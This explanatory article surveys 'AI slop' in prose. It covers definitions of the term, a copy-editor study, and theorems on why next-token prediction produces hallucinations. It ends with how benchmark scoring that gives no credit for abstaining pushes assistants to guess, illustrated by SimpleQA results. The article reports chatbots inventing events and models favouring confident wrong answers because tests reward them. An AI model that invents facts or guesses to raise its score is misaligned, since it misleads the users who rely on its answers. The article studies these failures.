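# AI slop in prose: why plausible text departs from truth and outpaces human checking

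## What slop is and how a language model writes

AI slop is a pejorative term for text, images, sound and video that people make with generative artificial intelligence quickly, in quantity and with little care. In prose, the term covers web articles that exist only to attract search traffic, office reports that nobody has thought through, and chatbot answers that read well but are wrong. Large language models generate this prose. They learn from a very large body of text and then produce new text one small piece at a time. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT.

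### The word and its definitions

The word "slop" is much older than the technology. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces it to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime, while Fortune (2025) dates its first use to the 1700s, when it meant soft mud. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other culture they found lazy and all alike. After the release of image generators such as DALL·E 2, people began using it for AI pictures. In May 2024 the software developer Simon Willison took up a suggestion from a social media user called deepfates that "slop" should become the term for unwanted AI output, as "spam" had for unwanted email. *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) limits the term to output that someone generates mindlessly and thrusts on a person who did not ask for it. Willison's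 example was an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. The food bank exists, but any reviewer would have cut the entry.

Cambridge added an AI sense of "slop" in June 2025, and Merriam-Webster chose the word as its word of the year for 2025, defining it as "digital content of low quality" that people produce with AI, usually in quantity. MINT Lab's literature review *AI Slop* observes that this definition differs from Willison's. Willison judges the sender's conduct rather than the content, and later writers have not settled which matters.

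In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any formal definition will separate slop from everything else. They instead describe a family resemblance, a set of features that most members of a group share although no single feature is essential. The features are superficial competence, asymmetric effort and mass producibility. Superficial competence means that the output displays a skill that a person would need training to acquire, but has little substance, craft or intention to communicate. Their example is an AI-written office memo with good grammar. Asymmetric effort means that a short prompt replaces the work the output would otherwise require. Mass producibility means that the output suits a system that makes and distributes such things at scale, even if each item has only one intended reader.

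Kommers and colleagues see some value in slop. People want more specialised material than human authors can profitably supply, and AI can fill the gap because its production costs are near zero. Critics have also been wrong before. The art critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs as kitsch, but Americans now call them the Great American Songbook. This defence works best for entertainment and is much weaker when a reader needs the correct dose or date.

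*AI Slop*, a September 2026 draft article by the law professors Silbey and Hartzog, proposes a definition of slop for law and policy. It defines slop as any output of a "probabilistic automated system" that takes little effort to make, "asymmetrically burdens recipients" and tends to degrade the cultural domain it enters. Each part is a matter of degree, so a work can be more or less sloppy. Quality is not one of the criteria. HaystackID, a firm that handles electronic evidence, points out in its account of the draft that the definition therefore excludes a clumsy first draft but includes a polished report that nobody vouches for. The definition also excludes AI-generated earthquake alerts, which take little effort and leave recipients to bear the errors but do not degrade their domain. It is hard to apply because a reader who has only the text cannot see how much effort went into it, and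 a single report cannot show whether a whole field is in decline.

Furze (2026), in *What is AI slop?*, prefers a Bluesky user's shorter definition to the dictionary's: slop takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. Willison (2025) republished a definition of "workslop" based on the same idea, as polished office work that the receiver has to interpret, correct or redo. For prose, these definitions share a workable core. Slop is text that looks competent, took little effort to make, is easy to mass-produce and lacks the substance it appears to have, but none of the definitions requires it to be false.

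### Can anyone measure it?

Participants in a Columbia University workshop thought the term "slop" was often counterproductive and hard to define precisely, according to Columbia SIPA's *"AI Slop" and the Information Ecosystem*. To learn what people react to when they use the term, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define slop and list its marks. Only 11 had come across the word in connection with AI. The researchers coded the answers and merged overlapping codes, which left seven under three headings. Information utility covers density (how much substance a text has for its length) and relevance. Information quality covers factuality and bias. Style quality covers structure (repetition and stock templates), coherence and tone.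 Nine of the 19 answers mentioned relevance, seven mentioned factuality and seven mentioned repetition.

Five professional copy-editors tried the scheme on a small batch of texts and argued over its terms, and three of them then did the main task. Each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries. The news set mixed human-written articles with versions from language models, some of which were prompted to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. For each text, the editor first marked yes or no for whether it was slop, then highlighted the offending passages and coded them. The three editors had 45 articles and 10 answers in common, so the researchers could compare their judgments.

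The editors agreed fairly well on which passages to highlight, with 64 to 80 per cent of highlights overlapping, depending on the pair, but they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa runs low when one answer is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. But Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was still only 0.07 to 0.21. The choice of measure matters even more for the individual codes. Factuality (0.75), bias (0.73), density (0.55) and coherence (0.51) look dependable by AC1, but no code has a kappa above 0.18. Editors were more likely to call a text slop when they had highlighted more passages in it (a correlation of 0.63), so the most likely explanation is that they notice many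 of the same bad sentences but differ over how many make a text slop.

Software was poor at predicting the editors' verdicts. Statistical models that used only features of sentence structure came closest, scoring 0.64 or 0.68, depending on the method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. These labelled between 3 and 8 per cent of the texts as slop, while the humans labelled about 35 per cent, and they identified at most 12 per cent of the texts that the humans had labelled as slop. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But where professional editors agree with each other little better than chance, even a newer model has no stable verdict to match.

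Part of the trouble with the word "slop" is that it covers false, empty and formulaic writing alike. Three passages, each marked by all three editors, show these faults. One wrongly attributed a remark about climate change and steroids to the Princeton scientist Michael Oppenheimer. Another described how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators, which the editors considered irrelevant, whether or not it was true. A third mentioned a "secret code" near the sell-by date and then repeated the point.

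Any of these faults can occur without the others. An accurate memo that tells its readers nothing is slop, and a book that a historian spent ten years writing can contain a wrong date. Which faults matter also depends on the purpose of the text. In the short answers, factuality and structure were the strongest predictors of a slop verdict. In the news articles, relevance, density, bias, coherence and tone were significant predictors, but factuality was not. This may be because an editor can see padding just by reading, but has to look up a claim to find out that it is false.

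### How a language model writes

False claims look like true ones partly because of how a language model produces text. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then draws one token, usually favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, a process called next-token prediction. To calculate the probabilities, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which Fisher (2024) compares to map coordinates in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. "Dog" and "cat" might share a position on some dimensions and differ on others, making "dogs bark" likely and "cats bark" unlikely.

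Given the opening "The capital of France", a language model might assign "is" a probability of 0.8 and spread the rest over "was", "has" and thousands of other tokens (the figures here are invented). If it draws "is", it then works from "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of perhaps 0.95. After "Paris", the most likely token is a full stop, which completes the sentence. The model produces a true sentence here because, as Fisher explains with the same example, sentences that name Paris as the capital of France far outnumber those that name Berlin.

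A model can also be given the opening "The first schoolteacher in the village was". If the training text contains no record of the village, fifty names might each get a probability of 0.02. The model still draws one of them, and the finished sentence reads as smoothly as the sentence about Paris. No step in the procedure involves the referent, the actual person the name should identify. The procedure provides plausibility, which is a good fit with the patterns of the training text, whether or not the result is true.

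Models acquire these probabilities in pretraining. Engineers have the model predict each next token in a huge corpus, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that the corpus contains jokes, fiction, opinions and mistakes alongside reliable information. Nobody has consistently checked it for truth. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, on ratings from people who compare answers, or on automatic rewards, such as a test of whether code runs. Truth can become a goal at this stage, since raters can favour accurate answers. But Wachter and colleagues cite evidence that raters also favour answers that sound assertive or match their existing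 beliefs.

Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". When a model should abstain depends on its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it assigns match how often the corresponding outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated model gives 70 per cent to each of a thousand statements, about 700 of them are true. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. The model with fifty candidate schoolteachers at 0.02 each may be perfectly calibrated, yet the name it prints will be wrong 49 times in 50. Abstaining would avoid the error, and researchers have derived formal bounds on how often a model that always answers must be wrong.

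A hallucination is a plausible statement, given as fact, that is false or has no basis. The village schoolteacher is one, and so is an invented reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. A faithfulness error is a statement in a summary or answer that the supplied source does not support. A statement can be one or both. If a summary of a newspaper article adds a correct date that the article lacks, it contains a faithfulness error. If it repeats the article's own mistake, it is faithful but false. Wachter and colleagues reproduce an example of both. In December 2023, when asked why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson was under indictment, Microsoft's Bing chatbot described a political scandal, although Johnson had never been indicted. The answer linked to a Financial Times story on the recent troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump and mixed up the facts about the two men.

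### Careless speech and bullshit

Errors of that size at least make readers suspicious. Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors that only an expert would catch. They call the wider class "careless speech", meaning text that answers a factual prompt, sounds authoritative, and has at least one of several defects. These include falsehood and invention, but also one-sided sources, missing context, missing signs of uncertainty, missing references, and references or summaries that do not match the works they point to. The harm builds slowly as individual readers form slightly wrong beliefs, and shared knowledge erodes as people repeat the text and developers train new models on it. Wachter and colleagues find few duties in European law that would cover this harm, so they propose a new one for the companies that provide the models. Their concept is broad enough that an accurate answer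 without a source can count as careless, so the amount of careless speech is no guide to the amount of error. They also make a narrower claim that is easier to test: such text is quick and cheap to generate, but finding what is wrong with it takes independent expertise, time and the willingness to apply them.

Others borrow a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay "On Bullshit" contrasts the liar, who rejects the authority of the truth, with the bullshitter, who ignores it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the outputs of language models are at least "soft" bullshit, text produced without concern for its truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what is going on. Fisher replies that language models can bullshit but need not. Because a thing without intentions is not a speaker, Fisher replaces indifference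 with a test that applies to machines, which is whether the system answers a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing the content of its answer for truth. In October 2023, when prompted about John Major, another former prime minister, falling into a pond, ChatGPT invented a full account of the misstep, including the photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. The two answers cannot show what had changed inside the system, and Fisher leaves the cause open, but they do show that ChatGPT can respond to such a prompt without inventing a story.

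It is useful to ask when a model invents things, because evidence can settle that question. The complaint about slop in prose rests on two claims. The first is that training for plausibility produces unsupported statements under conditions that an observer can identify in advance, such as when the training text barely mentions a subject. This claim would fail if errors fell at random, or if post-training taught models to abstain wherever they lack grounds. The second is that checking whether such statements are reliable takes more time and expertise than producing them. This claim would fail if readers could spot the bad passages at a glance, or if search and automated checkers could check a text about as easily as a model writes it.

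## Mathematical results: why predicting text produces false statements

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Maria Lindqvist's birthday is", and its training text never gives the birthday of this invented person. Leaving out 29 February, there are 365 possible dates, and nothing in the data favours one over another. Pretraining scores the model by its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has a loss of about 5.90, whichever date is right. A model that puts half of its probability on 3 March and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of 0.69 if 3 March is right and 6.59 if any other date is, which averages 6.57. The even split has the lowest expected loss, so it is the best forecast the data allow. But the program still draws one date to complete the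 sentence, and the fluent sentence it produces is wrong 364 times in 365.

We can infer little about a model's output as a whole from one absent birthday. The theorems below extend the case to other kinds of error and quantify how often such errors must occur.

### Theorem 1: writing is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compare writing a valid text with deciding whether a finished text is valid, which they call the "is-it-valid" problem. Any language model can act as a classifier for this problem, because it assigns a probability to every text and we can accept those above a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is bad at recognizing valid texts must also be bad at writing them. The result is useful because statisticians already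 understand the main reasons classifiers fail.

The theorem needs a few definitions. Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, each of which belongs either to the valid texts V or to the errors E, and let |V| and |E| be the sizes of these two groups. The training text comes from a probability distribution p, which never produces an error, so the data are perfect. The trained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to E. In the judging task, half of the test texts come from p and the other half are errors picked evenly at random from E. The judge accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test texts that it gets wrong. Finally, T is the set of all texts above the cut-off, and δ is the difference, ignoring its sign, between the probability that p̂ gives to T and the probability that p gives to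 T. Theorem 1 then holds for every model:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. Above it, the judge's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test texts, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. Below the cut-off, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Half of the test texts come from p, which produces only valid texts, so the total probability that p places below the cut-off is twice the share of test texts that are mistakes of this kind. The model places the same total there, to within δ. Valid texts account for little of the model's total, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors, and adding the two parts gives the theorem.

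For Maria Lindqvist's birthday, the bound is very close to the actual error rate. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, the even forecast gives each date 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ one half. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

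A model with a large δ can escape the bound, but cross-entropy training works against a large δ. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the cut-off by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, has magnitude δ. For example, if 70 per cent of the training text lies above the cut-off but only 60 per cent of the model's output does, δ is 0.1, and raising s slightly would lower the loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such change can lower it further, so the model's δ must be close to 0.

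This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to imitate the rescaling, which seems a modest assumption for a large network. It also requires much less than full calibration, since δ compares two totals at a single cut-off. Even a useless model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0. Anyone with samples of the training text and the model's output can estimate δ by counting how many of each lie above the cut-off.

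### Theorem 3: missing mass and facts that appear once

Theorem 1 does not establish how often the judge fails. For facts that follow no pattern, an old statistical method provides an estimate. Suppose that a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and that 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not in the collection is the total probability of all unseen species, called the missing mass. Alan Turing's estimate of it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of the sample that consists of such singletons, in this case 20 per cent. The estimate works because if one butterfly is removed at random, its species is missing from the other 999 exactly when it was a singleton, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

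Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to what they call arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. Each prompt has a single correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of the other prompts. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a prompt with either its correct answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of these examples whose prompt appears exactly once with an answer. If 200 of 1,000 examples each concern a different obscure person and the other 800 concern eight celebrities, sr is 20 per cent, although those 200 people make up 96 per cent of everyone in the data.

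The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turns on one observation. Training cannot depend on answers that the data do not contain. For the prompts without an answer in the data, one may therefore imagine that chance picks the correct answers only after training has finished. The judge then has nothing to go on and is wrong about half the time. Doubling its failures, as in Theorem 1, gives the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates the missing mass. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, every training method therefore yields a model with

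err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The 2 is the number of valid responses to a prompt, namely the correct answer and an abstention. The term with √N allows for bad luck in the sampling.

If sr is 20 per cent, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and δ is 0, the result depends only on the size of the training set.

| | N = 10,000 | N = 100 million |
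|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Subtract the sampling term | 0.903 | 0.015 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | −0.708 | 0.180 |

For 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is negative and therefore uninformative. It first rises above zero at roughly 330,000 examples and reaches 18 per cent at 100 million. A model trained on a small set may still make errors. By the guarantee in the supplement, Turing's estimate is already accurate to about six percentage points at 10,000 observations, with 99 per cent confidence. Most of the bound's looseness comes from later steps of the proof.

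Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound in Theorem 3. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data and, for all other prompts, spreads its answers evenly over the possible dates. At 100 million examples its error rate is at most 20.1 per cent, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in this setting. This model answers every singleton correctly, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays are absent from the data. Singletons matter only because they indicate how often questions will concern such people, and only if the questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Someone who asked only about obscure people would see a much higher error rate.

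### What escapes the bound

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. If it abstains on every question, it makes no errors, and Theorem 1 permits this because δ becomes large enough to cancel the rest of the bound. Adding abstentions to the training text does not eliminate them. If the training text answers birthday questions 70 per cent of the time, a calibrated model also answers them 70 per cent of the time, even when it has no information about the answer. To avoid the errors, it must abstain more often than its training text does, which makes it a worse predictor of that text. Post-training can make a model do this, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Developers have less reason to train models to abstain when the tests they use give no credit for it.

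Repetition also helps models avoid errors. Most country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to 0 and the bound does not imply any errors. Models rarely get them wrong, and the same goes for Einstein's birthday. A fact can also follow from a pattern. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen the comparison, and spelling is regular enough to learn in much the same way. The errors that Theorem 3 predicts are therefore concentrated in details that follow no rule and appear in few texts, such as a date in an obituary or a remark in the minutes of a town meeting.

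References to books and articles do not fit this account. The same title usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other people's bibliographies, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. A lower bound near zero still allows errors, and they suggest that the model represents such facts poorly. They illustrate the idea with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model makes the same prediction, because both end in "out of", although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it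 was trained on. Modern models do not have this defect, and Kalai and colleagues do not identify the one that would explain invented references. They say only that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

### Limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain more exactly how a model can fail on facts it has seen. They eliminate missing mass by assuming that the training data contain every fact and no mistakes. The model only has to tell the facts apart from all other plausible claims, but it doesn't have enough memory to store all the facts exactly.

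As an analogy, suppose a bank clerk must check customers' ten-digit passwords but has room to record only the last three digits of each. The clerk never rejects a correct password, but accepts about one wrong password in a thousand and cannot tell which acceptances were mistakes.

Guo and Li prove that errors of this shape make the best use of memory when facts are rare among plausible claims. Their model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and they grade it with the same kind of logarithmic loss as in pretraining. For a fixed amount of memory, the best possible model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of 0, but gives the remaining share, q, the same confidence as facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, one false claim in 1,024 passes for true, and with 20 bits about one in a million does. Even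 these small shares can include many false claims, because the number of possible false claims is vast. There are ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so at 20 bits per fact nearly ten million false ones would look as certain as the true ones.

Guo and Li show that having the model answer only when its confidence is high does not filter out these false statements, because any threshold that lets the facts through also lets through the false claims with the same confidence. More generally, a stricter rule for accepting claims can reduce false acceptances only if the model rejects more facts or uses more memory.

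Their experiments fit the theorem fairly well. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and some false strings received scores as high as the true ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about two billion adjustable values, on 10,000 numbers that were either random or real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. In twelve such runs, the model's scores carried 14 to 22 per cent more information about each fact than the theoretical minimum for its error rate. The excess was about the same for random numbers and real ISBNs, even though real ISBNs contain regularities such as publishers' prefixes.

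This is a promising but incomplete explanation of invented references. The models in these experiments scored strings that the researchers supplied and did not write references themselves. The theorem also does not give the number of bits that a commercial assistant has available for an article's title. Guo and Li argue only that this number is far smaller than the size of the network suggests, because grammar and reasoning compete for the same space and do more to lower the loss. If they are right, a model may not store even a frequently mentioned reference well enough to distinguish it from a fake. Looking titles up in an outside database should then help, because the database supplies the memory that the model lacks.

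### How much depends on the assumptions

Theorem 3 builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The paper's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard is more useful if it can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but nearly every complete sentence of this kind that a program makes up is false. Good prediction and truthful writing therefore conflict even when the training data is perfect. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the lunch posts it writes.

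The 2023 theorem doesn't cover prompts or abstentions, and it works only where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. At 99 per cent confidence, it subtracts a term equal to 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. This term is negligible for lunches. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates to each right one, it is 0.82, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 20 per cent, however large the training set. Theorem 3 subtracts only 2/364 instead, but its sampling term is larger, at 0.90 for 10,000 examples compared with 0.07 in the 2023 theorem.

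Both theorems treat the truth of unseen answers as random. Kalai and Vempala's version of this assumption, which they call regularity, is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep regularity but ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Since the data contain only facts, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that almost all innovation is also hallucination. For example, if at most a million statements are true and a trillion are absent from the data, then with 99 per cent probability, at least 99.99 per cent of the innovation rate falls on falsehoods. Nearly all unseen statements are false, so a model that spreads its probability over many of them mostly produces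 falsehoods, and a model that concentrates on a few has no basis for choosing the true ones.

So giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. More training data does not help if the innovation rate stays the same, though it might well lower that rate.

This conclusion depends a good deal on the framework's definition of a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. If a model has learned from a sample of Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But their judges, one human and four automated, decided only whether each output could be a review, and a review that makes sense can still be false.

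The regularity assumption suits birthdays, since one person's date of birth reveals nothing about another's, but it suits chemistry much less well, because known compounds make some untested formulas likelier than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original assumptions leave a model almost no chance of writing a statement that is both new and true, which would rule out discovery. They add a "frontier" of statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each of these statements has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on the frontier will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, negligible calibration error and no probability assigned to unseen statements beyond the frontier, about 10 per cent of its output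 would be new and true and another 10 per cent new and false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied how many facts appeared only once in the training data. Models with more such facts recovered more correct answers from test sets newer than their training data. A high singleton rate can therefore have benefits too. How many of a model's new statements are false depends heavily on whether the subject has a structure the model can learn.

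Errors can eventually stop in a different idealised setting, called generation in the limit, where an algorithm sees an endless list of correct strings from an unknown formal language and has to produce new ones. If the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (a countable collection), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that for some larger collections success is possible only if errors continue at a certain rate. The strings need not be about anything, so these results have little bearing on errors about facts such as birthdays. But they do show that learning from correct examples alone does not always force errors to continue. The errors in Theorem 3 come from having finite data about facts without a pattern.

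### From idealised data to deployed assistants

Theorems 1 and 3 are informative about a model at the end of pretraining, when there is reason to expect a small δ. The assistants people use have also gone through post-training. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning. Calibration on an exam is not the same as δ, but the change is in the direction that weakens the bound. The theorems may set no minimum error rate for a model that has learned to abstain.

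Assistants still give answers that they should withhold. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion. One would expect this from a pretrained model given a rare abbreviation, but three answers to one question cannot show whether pretraining, post-training or something else was responsible.

A real product's error rate may differ from the 18 per cent figure. Real training text contains mistakes and duplicates, and users do not ask about facts in proportion to how often they appear on the web. Kalai and colleagues expect such departures from the ideal to raise a pretrained model's error rate, while search tools and post-training can lower an assistant's. Outsiders usually cannot calculate the bound, because doing so requires counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and Das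 and Srivastava note that these data are rarely available for commercial models. Even a developer with full access would have to decide when two differently worded sentences state the same fact.

The theorems also do not cover faithfulness errors, which a model makes about a source it has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, because a system could in principle check its output against the source and remove whatever the source does not support. Models still make these errors, even when instructed to use only the source, so gaps in the training data cannot fully explain false statements.

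## Tests of scoring and feedback: why assistants still guess

The theorems on pretraining do not rule out a cure for hallucination, because a model can learn to abstain afterwards. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the Nature paper, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Vempala's explanation is that it has not done so because the usual tests give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. A model that guesses then scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

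### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always scores higher on average than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. There are finitely many possible answers and one of them must be right, so at least one has a positive probability.

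OpenAI gives the example of a birthday the model does not know, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses gets about ten right and gives about 3,640 false dates. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right, rises slightly, and the false dates do not lower it.

A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if p exceeds the threshold

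t = L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of p.

| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Threshold t | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

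A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for "I don't know". If that answer earns 75 per cent credit, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the same scores as the version with the penalty.

No single value of L suits every question. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from an MIT lecture, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out that a wrong birthday may do no harm in conversation but a lot in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. They therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess only when the rule favors it, as a student can who knows how the examiner marks wrong answers.

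A comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how much the scoring rule matters. Both models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without a scoring rule and then with the instruction that errors carried no penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
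| GPT-5-mini, errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, the same answers would score −56.2 points per hundred questions for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the instructions encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and overtook o4-mini on accuracy. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right. Most of its earlier abstentions had been good decisions, but plain accuracy had counted them all as failures.

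### What popular benchmarks count

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how the benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards treat abstention. Nine of the ten benchmarks gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice exams without such an option, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty both count as failures.

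The exception was WildBench, where language models give answers to real users' requests a mark out of ten. But an abstention might still get only 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some factual errors could get 5 or 6. Some less prominent tests do reward abstention. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests can outweigh the main ones, and would rather change how the main ones are scored.

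The survey shows what these leaderboards reward, but not how strongly they affect models. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed effect is indirect, in that developers compare versions of a model by their scores and keep the data and training methods that raise them, so a method that makes a model more cautious may look worse. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how often developers reject a method for that reason. Their main experiment tests only whether the scores would give a developer reason to reject one.

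### The SimpleQA experiment

They tested a simple consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". A model that invents a date will often invent a different one the second time, though it may repeat the same mistake. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one.

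Kalai and colleagues applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, using all 4,326 questions, one of which asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
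|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(The notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5, so the second row may belong to the later model.)

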